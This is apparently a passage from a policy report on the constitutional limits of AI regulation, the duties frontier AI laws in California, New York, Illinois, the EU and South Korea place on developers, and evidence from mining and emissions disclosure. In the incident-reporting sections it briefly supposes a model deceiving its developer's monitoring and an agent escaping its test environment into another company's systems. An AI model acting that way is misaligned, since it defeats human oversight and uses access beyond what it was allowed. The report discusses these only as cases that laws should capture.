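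Congress has more freedom with an office that serves only Congress. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist it with its own functions (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Such an office could test AI models and report to committees, but it couldn't issue licences or impose fines.

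### Making developers disclose facts

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it, so companies can challenge reporting mandates as compelled speech. The outcome depends largely on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | What the government must show | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*Zauderer*) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the government's aim, and not unduly burdensome | Fee terms in lawyers' advertisements |
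| Intermediate (*Central Hudson*) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | A company's own greenhouse gas emissions |
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | Social media companies' reports on hate speech |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised no-win, no-fee services to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because a business has little reason to object to stating plain facts about its own terms.

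In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made certain pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post notices about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Court refused because the notices described services the clinics didn't provide and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested questions. California settled the case the next year and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

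AI companies therefore have a reason to argue that a required disclosure expresses an opinion. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 to block A.B. 2013, California's law on training data. The law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including the data's sources and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues.

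Bernal applied the intermediate test, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He reasoned that the summaries give customers facts they can use to choose between models, and that nothing in the law is meant to influence the models' output. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced evidence. xAI had also called the law too vague, in part because it doesn't define "dataset", but Bernal pointed out that the company had used the word with ease in its own complaint.

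xAI's other main argument is that the law takes its property by exposing trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that this depends on how much detail the state demands and on whether a developer could reasonably expect secrecy when it assembled the data. A.B. 2013 reaches back to models released since January 2022, which helps xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published quite general summaries, and if California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable. California's frontier AI law, S.B. 53, reduces this legal risk by letting developers redact trade secrets, though the public then learns less.

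xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026 to reverse Bernal's order, and the court had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The test the court chooses could matter more than whether this law survives. If the judges apply strict scrutiny and find a violation, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer with a group that supports California in the case, expects the state to win. But even the intermediate test would give companies better grounds to sue, and Rashkovich worries that repeated requests for injunctions could lead courts to block and reinstate AI laws unpredictably.

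The same court's 9 November ruling on two California climate laws may indicate which reporting mandates it would allow. The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The first covers emissions by suppliers, customers and others, which companies often have to estimate. The second covers how climate change might harm the business, which requires predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

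By analogy, training-data summaries and incident reports look fairly safe, because they describe things the developer has done or seen. Safety frameworks are harder to classify. A developer that lists the tests it runs is stating facts about its own work, but one that must estimate the risk of a catastrophe is making a prediction, much as in the climate-risk reports. A state could argue that this risk comes from the developer's own product, but lawmakers would still be safer requiring procedures and test results than forecasts.

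Legislatures should also write each requirement so that it can remain in force if a court strikes down the others. The Ninth Circuit sent the emissions law back to a lower court to decide whether its valid parts can remain in force without the rest. If they can't, California may lose even the reporting rules that the judges found acceptable.

### Requiring approval before release

Courts are particularly suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that stop people from publishing something until officials approve it. It isn't clear that releasing an AI model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software, and a federal district court agreed that software can be speech. The Ninth Circuit didn't extend this to object code, the version that instructs a machine rather than a human reader, and its ruling never became binding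 precedent. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Even if a court protected the weights as speech, Mark and Scher expect it to accept licensing with proper procedural safeguards. The classic safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, allow prompt review by a judge, and bear the burden of proof. Putting that burden on the government would clash with a law that makes developers prove their models safe. Courts have since required less when a permit doesn't depend on what the applicant wants to say, and the government would argue that it is judging what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses.

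Making AI research secret would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### Protecting or displacing state laws

Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, when the two conflict, or when Congress has left no room for state law. A president's order can't override state law by itself. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that Texas didn't have to, because neither a statute nor a treaty gave the president the power to require it.

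Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws therefore had to work through other means, such as lawsuits, grant conditions and possible agency rules. An agency's rule can override state law only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject, and since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves whether it did. By May 2026 the Justice Department and xAI were challenging Colorado's AI law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

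Congress can override state AI laws, but it must do so by regulating people and companies rather than by giving orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting because it gave such an order. A federal law that simply barred states from passing AI laws would invite the same objection. Drafters can avoid this by giving developers a right to operate free of certain state rules.

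Where Congress has not legislated, challengers can contest state laws under the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening trade with other states. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California, which gets nearly all its pork from outside the state, had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. The producers argued that a state can't in effect control farming beyond its borders, but the Court rejected any such general rule because the law treated Californian and other farmers alike.

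A state AI law that applies equally to every developer serving the state's residents should survive on the same reasoning, even if it changes how companies train models in other states. Some risk remains, because four justices would have let the pork producers try to prove that the burden that law put on trade outweighed its benefits. A law that covered models with no connection to the state would be more likely to be struck down.

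### Attaching conditions to grants

Congress can also pay states to change their laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let it withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The condition was clear, it related to road safety, and the money at stake was less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget. But in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found it coercive to threaten states that refused to expand Medicaid with the loss of all their federal Medicaid money, which came to more than 10% of the average state's budget.

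If a federal law withheld a small broadband grant from states with strict AI rules, the amount would clearly be too small to count as coercion. The law would be more open to the challenge that broadband is unrelated to AI safety, although courts have rarely struck down a condition for that reason. The law must also state the condition clearly before a state accepts the money, so a condition that an agency adds on its own to an existing grant is much harder to defend.

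### Compelling testimony and documents

The power to investigate is one of a legislature's least restricted powers. In the 1920s, the Senate investigated why the Justice Department under Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute corruption. When his brother Mally, a banker, refused a summons to appear, the Senate had him arrested. The Supreme Court upheld the arrest in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), reasoning that a legislature can't write laws well without information and that people often don't volunteer it. An inquiry only has to concern a subject on which Congress could legislate. With AI bills pending in both chambers, a committee could easily show that a developer's safety tests meet this requirement.

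A committee can't hold a hearing simply to punish a company, and it has to make clear how its questions relate to the inquiry. An executive can refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but a company has no such right. Witnesses can't refuse to answer just because they would reveal a trade secret, though committees often agree to keep trade secrets confidential.

Presidents have more protection from congressional subpoenas. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees subpoenaed Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the request was broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how heavily the subpoena would burden the president. A committee seeking records of a president's personal investments in AI companies would have to satisfy this test,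 but one seeking the companies' own records generally wouldn't.

### Vetoes in the European Union

The EU allows roughly the kind of legislative veto that *Chadha* forbids. Its treaties let a law empower the Commission to change "non-essential" parts of that law through a delegated act, and the AI Act does this for the compute threshold. Parliament, by a majority of all its members, or the Council, by a qualified majority, can then block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. Either can also revoke the power. The Commission therefore has to propose a threshold that both will accept.

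Parliament has much less control over implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft. Parliament can object that the draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission only has to review the draft and can still adopt it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use an implementing act to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models and make it valid across the EU. Lawmakers who want a veto over a decision need to write the law so that the decision requires a delegated act instead.

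European judges have also enforced the limit on delegation more recently than American judges. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice granted the European Parliament's request to annul rules on sea border patrols, because the rules involved political choices that only the legislature could make.

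## What the enacted laws demand of AI developers

At least five enacted laws put duties specifically on the developers of frontier models. The EU's AI Act has done so since August 2025, and California's S.B. 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a law that Illinois passed in July 2026 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties don't start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills in mid-2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier laws.

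The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's. Illinois followed the same template. The California and New York laws both include a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one part of either law, the rest can survive.

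| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | At least 10^26, plus two other criteria |
| Revenue floor | None | Above $500 million for the main duties | Same as California | Same as California | None |
| Safety framework | Through the code of practice | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it, from 2028 | Risk management system, not published |
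| Risk assessment | Test the model, assess and reduce risks | Publish a summary at release | Publish a summary at release | Publish a summary at release | Assess and reduce risks, send results to the ministry |
| Transparency report | Technical documentation, mostly not public | At release | At release | At release | None for frontier models as such |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | None fixed |
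| Enforcer | Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general and the emergency agency | Science ministry |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| Whistleblower protection | General EU directive | Staff who handle severe risks | None | Staff who handle severe risks | None specific to frontier AI |
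| Who can change the threshold | Commission, subject to veto | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature | Government, by decree |

### Which models and companies the laws cover

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others, so many more models exceed it. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Outsiders have to estimate these operation counts because developers don't have to publish them, and the real number of models above 10^26 may well be higher.

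The EU also has a lower tier, which CSIS says starts at 10^23 operations. Above that, a developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The safety duties begin at 10^25 operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

The US states count computation beyond the main training run. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. This partly answers the objection that compute thresholds miss recent gains, but the total still excludes extra computation while people use the model. It also doesn't clearly include the computation behind a large model whose answers a developer uses to train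 a small one, a technique called distillation. An early version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered some distilled models, but New York's lawmakers dropped that provision.

Michigan's bill would set its thresholds in dollars instead of computing operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if the developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the past year. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. A cost threshold covers cheap but capable models from well-funded developers, but it becomes stricter or looser as chip prices change.

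South Korea adds two criteria to its compute threshold. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a wide and significant impact on fundamental rights. These criteria exempt large but harmless models. They also make the law harder to apply, because a developer can calculate training compute in advance but can only guess what officials will consider cutting-edge.

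All three US states then divide developers by revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control. Only large developers have to write safety frameworks. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that it might need another law if their models became dangerous.

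Revenue is a poor proxy for the ability to do harm. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet on sale would count as small, even if it had spent more on a training run than some large developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while the bill was moving through the legislature. The lower threshold would have exempted fewer companies, but it would still have exempted the start-up.

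### How S.B. 53 makes a company's promises enforceable

S.B. 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but sets almost no safety standards itself. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. The law allows a civil penalty when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but only the attorney general can sue for it.

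Suppose a company's framework promises that two outside teams will test its safeguards before it releases any model with a high score on a biological weapons test. The company then releases such a model after one team has tested it. The attorney general has to prove only that the company promised two outside tests and released the model after one, which a court can decide without settling any scientific dispute. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, which might be impossible.

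However, the company chose the test, the score and the number of teams. S.B. 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" the use of outside evaluators, and it could apparently comply by writing that it uses none. The Assembly committee's analysis confirms that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the company to replace "two outside teams" with "outside testing where appropriate", because that promise is almost impossible to break. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9449* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, leaves a little less room for this because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic.

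The company can also change its promises. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but S.B. 53 sets no waiting period before the change takes effect. A developer could drop the two-team rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the old rule binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the text is unclear on this point. Requiring a notice period before any weakening would close this gap with little burden on anyone.

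Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of S.B. 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow, but the law makes those practices harder to drop quietly. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument depends on companies continuing to make specific promises once they can be penalized for breaking them. Lawmakers could check this by comparing successive versions of each company's framework.

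Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its most significant departure from the other two states. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which incorporates the amendments of the chamber where the bill began, requires that the auditor have access to unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short, and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

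The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The audit tests only whether the company followed its framework, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

### The European code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against intruders. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

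A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Developers that sign it can use their adherence to show that they comply with the Act. Under the same article, those that neither sign the code nor follow a European technical standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which takes more work and offers less certainty than signing.

Signatories write safety frameworks too, so much of the daily work is the same as in California. The two systems differ when a framework covers every topic but sets weak standards. A developer in California that follows such a framework has done what S.B. 53 requires. The Commission could still find that the same developer had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, because Article 55 imposes that duty regardless of what the framework promises.

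This gives the EU a stronger backstop but makes enforcement less predictable. A developer in California can read its own framework to learn what the state will enforce, while a developer that hasn't signed the European code has to guess what the Commission will consider adequate. Montagnes and Wolton's model suggests that this uncertainty can discourage investment even if the regulator turns out to be reasonable.

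California left outside evaluation optional, but the code requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified experts. CSIS reports that companies thought this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the code's measures for reducing technical risks, said that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The exception for missing experts makes sense because the evaluation industry is young and has few auditors, but it gives developers little reason to help that industry grow.

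The AI Act allows much larger fines than California's S.B. 53. Its Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. S.B. 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so California's attorney general could try to count one failure as many, but would need 300 violations to match the European maximum for that company.

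South Korea's law imposes duties similar to the EU's, but its penalties are unusually low. Developers must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, set up a risk management system and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says they may also have to take measures to protect users. The law covers foreign models that affect Korean users or markets. The top fine is about what a frontier developer might pay an engineer for a few weeks' work. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties in late 2025, but it has put off fines for at least a year. During that time it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life.

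### One developer at two levels of revenue

A hypothetical American developer with no Korean office trains a model on 3 × 10^26 operations. It releases the model in all five places in 2028, after the delayed duties in Illinois have begun. The model also meets Korea's two extra criteria. Its training compute is three times the threshold in the states and Korea and thirty times the threshold in the EU, so the only remaining variable is the developer's revenue.

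| | Previous year's revenue: $400 million | Previous year's revenue: $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU | All the duties for models with systemic risk | No change |
| South Korea | Risk assessment and mitigation, risk management system, results to the ministry, a representative in Korea | No change |
| California | Basic report at release, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | Adds a framework, published risk summaries, regular reports on internal use, an anonymous channel for staff, and fines |
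| New York | Basic report at release, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk | Adds a framework, published risk summaries, regular reports on internal use, registration, a share of the state office's costs, and fines |
| Illinois | Basic report at release, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | Adds everything that California adds, plus a yearly audit, registration and a share of the agency's costs |

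The smaller company's basic report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Most companies would publish this anyway to attract customers. Only a large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Those summaries are probably the part of the state laws most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because they can include predictions.

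The smaller company still has to report critical safety incidents. For example, if it discovers that its model has been deceiving the company's monitoring software in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, it must tell California within 15 days and the other two states within 72 hours. But the main penalty clause in each state covers only large developers, so the attorney general can't use it to fine a smaller company that fails to report. This makes reporting close to voluntary for the companies with the fewest safety staff. A one-line change to each penalty clause would fix this, and lawmakers could set a lower maximum fine for small firms if they worried about bankrupting them.

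If a developer's revenue rises from $400 million in 2027 to $600 million in 2028, the states treat it as large only from 1 January 2029. Illinois would require the developer's first audit arrangements about three months later. A developer owned by a bigger company might count as large from the start, because the test includes affiliates' revenue.

Registration in New York resembles licensing in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the law gives the state office no express power to reject a developer because its model is unsafe. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the fees it owes. The fees may matter more than the filing because they pay for an office to administer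 the law, so New York has partly avoided the problem of giving an agency new duties without money.

Almost nothing changes in the EU or South Korea. The developer's maximum EU fine stays close to €15 million, since 3% of turnover exceeds that only above €500 million. Korea requires a local representative from foreign companies with revenue of 1 trillion won, which AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* converts to about $700 million, or with 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services. The example suggests that the American revenue floor gives little relief to a developer that sells in Europe, since it must still assess and reduce its model's risks there. It does avoid the duty to publish its framework and the risk of state fines.

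### What developers don't have to report

The state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that harm has already occurred. Two of these cover death or bodily injury, resulting either from theft of or tampering with a model's weights or from a loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

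A developer doesn't have to tell California that a frontier model's weights were stolen until the theft has hurt someone, and by then the thieves could have passed copies to anybody. Likewise, if an AI agent escaped its test environment and spent a week inside another company's computers, that wouldn't count as a reportable loss of control unless someone got hurt. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that lawmakers deliberately narrowed some of the definitions to incidents that result in harm.

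The remaining category serves as an early warning, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and it applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion makes sense because developers might run fewer tests if they had to tell the state each time one provoked deception. The risk condition is more troublesome because the developer makes the first judgment about whether its own model has become more dangerous.

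The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out harms that build up slowly. A model that helped criminals commit 10,000 separate frauds might do billions of dollars in damage without any single incident reaching the threshold. The definition doesn't cover lawful activity by the federal government either, so a military accident could fall outside it.

The EU's list of serious incidents is much wider, and includes violations of fundamental rights, serious cybersecurity breaches and harm to the environment. Under the code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for lesser harms to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights would normally count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU gives developers longer than New York does to report a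 death, but requires them to report many more nonfatal incidents.

The other important trigger is release, because the state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a frontier model available to others. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, even if that model writes most of the company's code and helps train the next one. Large developers must still cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are normally due every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the responsible office to agree to it.

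The EU AI Act has a similar weakness. It defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market or puts a system into service. A company that only uses a model internally can therefore argue that it has no duties yet, though Article 55 covers risks from development once the company is a provider. Lawmakers worried about internal models would do better to tie the main duties to training or first use. New York's registration rule already applies to developing a model, so the approach is workable, at least in principle.

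Even the incident reports that developers file may not reach the legislature that required them. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, may pass them to lawmakers but doesn't have to. It must send the Legislature an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and New York's office must do the same from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois follows in 2029. There are so few frontier developers that a useful summary could reveal which company had the incident, so officials may leave out what lawmakers most need to know. A closed briefing for selected legislators would let officials share those details without identifying the company publicly.

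### Employees who come forward

A lawmaker who can't see a developer's internal models depends heavily on the people who work with them. California protects a "covered employee" who reports that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on how they are handling the report.

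The procedure favours the employee. A worker who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. The court can also award legal fees to a worker who wins. These rules apply to frontier developers of any size, so they are among the few parts of S.B. 53 with real force against a company below the revenue floor.

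But the definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to find a dangerous result isn't covered. Neither are contractors, whom companies often use for testing, because lawmakers removed them from the bill before passing it. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation. That law is less helpful in AI, because a company may develop an alarming model without breaking any law.

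Illinois uses the same narrow definition but lets employees report to its emergency management agency too. California's list of permitted recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports. New York removed its whistleblower clause, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity. In the EU, a general directive on whistleblowers applies to breaches of the AI Act, so the code of practice needs to add only a few measures.

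### Changing the rules later

California gave its officials very little power over the threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it, which New York City's hiring law failed to ensure. But the definitions change only if the Legislature passes another law. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered.

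New York set the compute threshold in the statute but gave its new office power to write rules and add reporting requirements. The office could require developers to report more after an incident, for example. It probably couldn't lower the threshold, because its rules can implement the statute's definition but not replace it. This arrangement suits a legislature that trusts officials to decide what information they need but wants to decide for itself which developers to regulate.

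Under Article 51 of the AI Act (2024), the European Commission can change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, although Parliament or the Council can block the change. South Korea's government set its threshold by decree and can amend it without a new law. In the delegation model, both should keep up with the technology better than California, but Korea's lawmakers have less protection against a government that wants to exempt favoured companies.

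The American states also planned for a federal law. California and New York let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard that the state has approved, but New York still requires a copy of each report. In Illinois, a federal standard can replace more of the state's law, but it must also match the state's requirements for risk assessment and independent audits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. A weak federal reporting rule therefore wouldn't excuse a developer from the Illinois audit unless Congress also preempted the state law.

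## Measured effects of the same tools in other industries

The frontier AI laws are too recent for anyone to have measured much of their effect. But legislatures have used reporting duties, deadlines and hearings elsewhere for decades, and economists and political scientists have studied the results. Several of the best studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among firms that a law covers with the change over the same period among similar firms that it doesn't. This isolates the law's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which critics often doubt.

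### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. The US companies among them also had four business days to announce any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards. The mine safety regulator already published all of this on its website, but few people visited the site, and it was often hard to tell which parent company owned a mine.

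Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, found that injuries and citations for safety violations both fell at mines owned by SEC-registered companies, compared with other mines. An earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), compared about 2,700 mines owned by 151 of these companies with 23,500 others between 2002 and 2013. Citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. For a company with 1,000 full-time miners, that is about two fewer serious injuries a year, from a starting point of about 15.

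Minor citations fell too, even though companies didn't have to disclose them, so the decline probably wasn't just a result of inspectors becoming more lenient once a citation could embarrass a company in front of its investors. The injury figures include only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, which are hard to hide. A more serious objection is that public anger after the disaster may have pushed large listed companies to improve anyway. Christensen and colleagues checked this against a 2006 safety law that also followed a mining disaster but covered every mine, and found that the two groups of mines responded alike. This makes public anger a less likely explanation, though 2010 may have been different.

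Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Before the new rule, share prices barely moved when the regulator posted an imminent danger order on its website, but afterwards they fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much when the order appeared in an SEC filing as well than when it appeared only on the website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* As safety improved, output per hour in the affected coal mines fell by about 7%, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by 0.9% of revenue.

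This is the most encouraging study of disclosure for AI policy, because the law only put existing information where investors would see it. But that information came largely from government inspectors, who must visit each underground mine at least four times a year and can issue fines or close it. The study therefore shows the effect of adding publicity to a working inspection system, and provides little evidence about publicity alone. The American frontier AI laws send no inspectors to developers, and only Illinois will require outside auditors. A legislature could copy the mining rule cheaply by requiring listed developers to include the auditors' main findings in their financial reports.

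### Toxic emissions that companies measured themselves

A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited publicity alone for the drop. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) compared companies with others in their industries. Those whose share prices fell most on the day the data became public later cut their emissions more than their peers. Konar and Cohen thought this was consistent with financial markets pushing companies to behave better, but these companies may also have had the cheapest cuts left to make.

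Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out that nobody had tracked toxic releases before the inventory began, so there was no earlier trend to compare with the fall. Bui found strong evidence that much of the improvement at petroleum refineries was a by-product of ordinary regulation. Refineries that spent more on controlling other air pollutants, which the law already limited, also released fewer toxic chemicals.

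Bui also found that earlier studies of share prices had wrongly treated each company's price change as a separate piece of evidence. All the companies' data came out on the same day, so other news that day could have moved their shares together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices. Bui thought the inventory had probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments information they used to write stricter rules. This is only one industry, so it doesn't overturn the findings for the others, but it does suggest that officials were the inventory's most important readers.

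The companies' self-reported figures were also doubtful. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large drops that companies reported. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the figures against Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30% of the numbers in many real-world datasets start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Guessed or invented figures tend not to follow it. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the pattern, which suggests that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

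Better oversight may improve self-reported emissions data. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) studied lead reporting around a major rule change in 2001 and found that the reports had become more accurate. But errors in the data can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters investigated data that seemed to show a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it was a false alarm.

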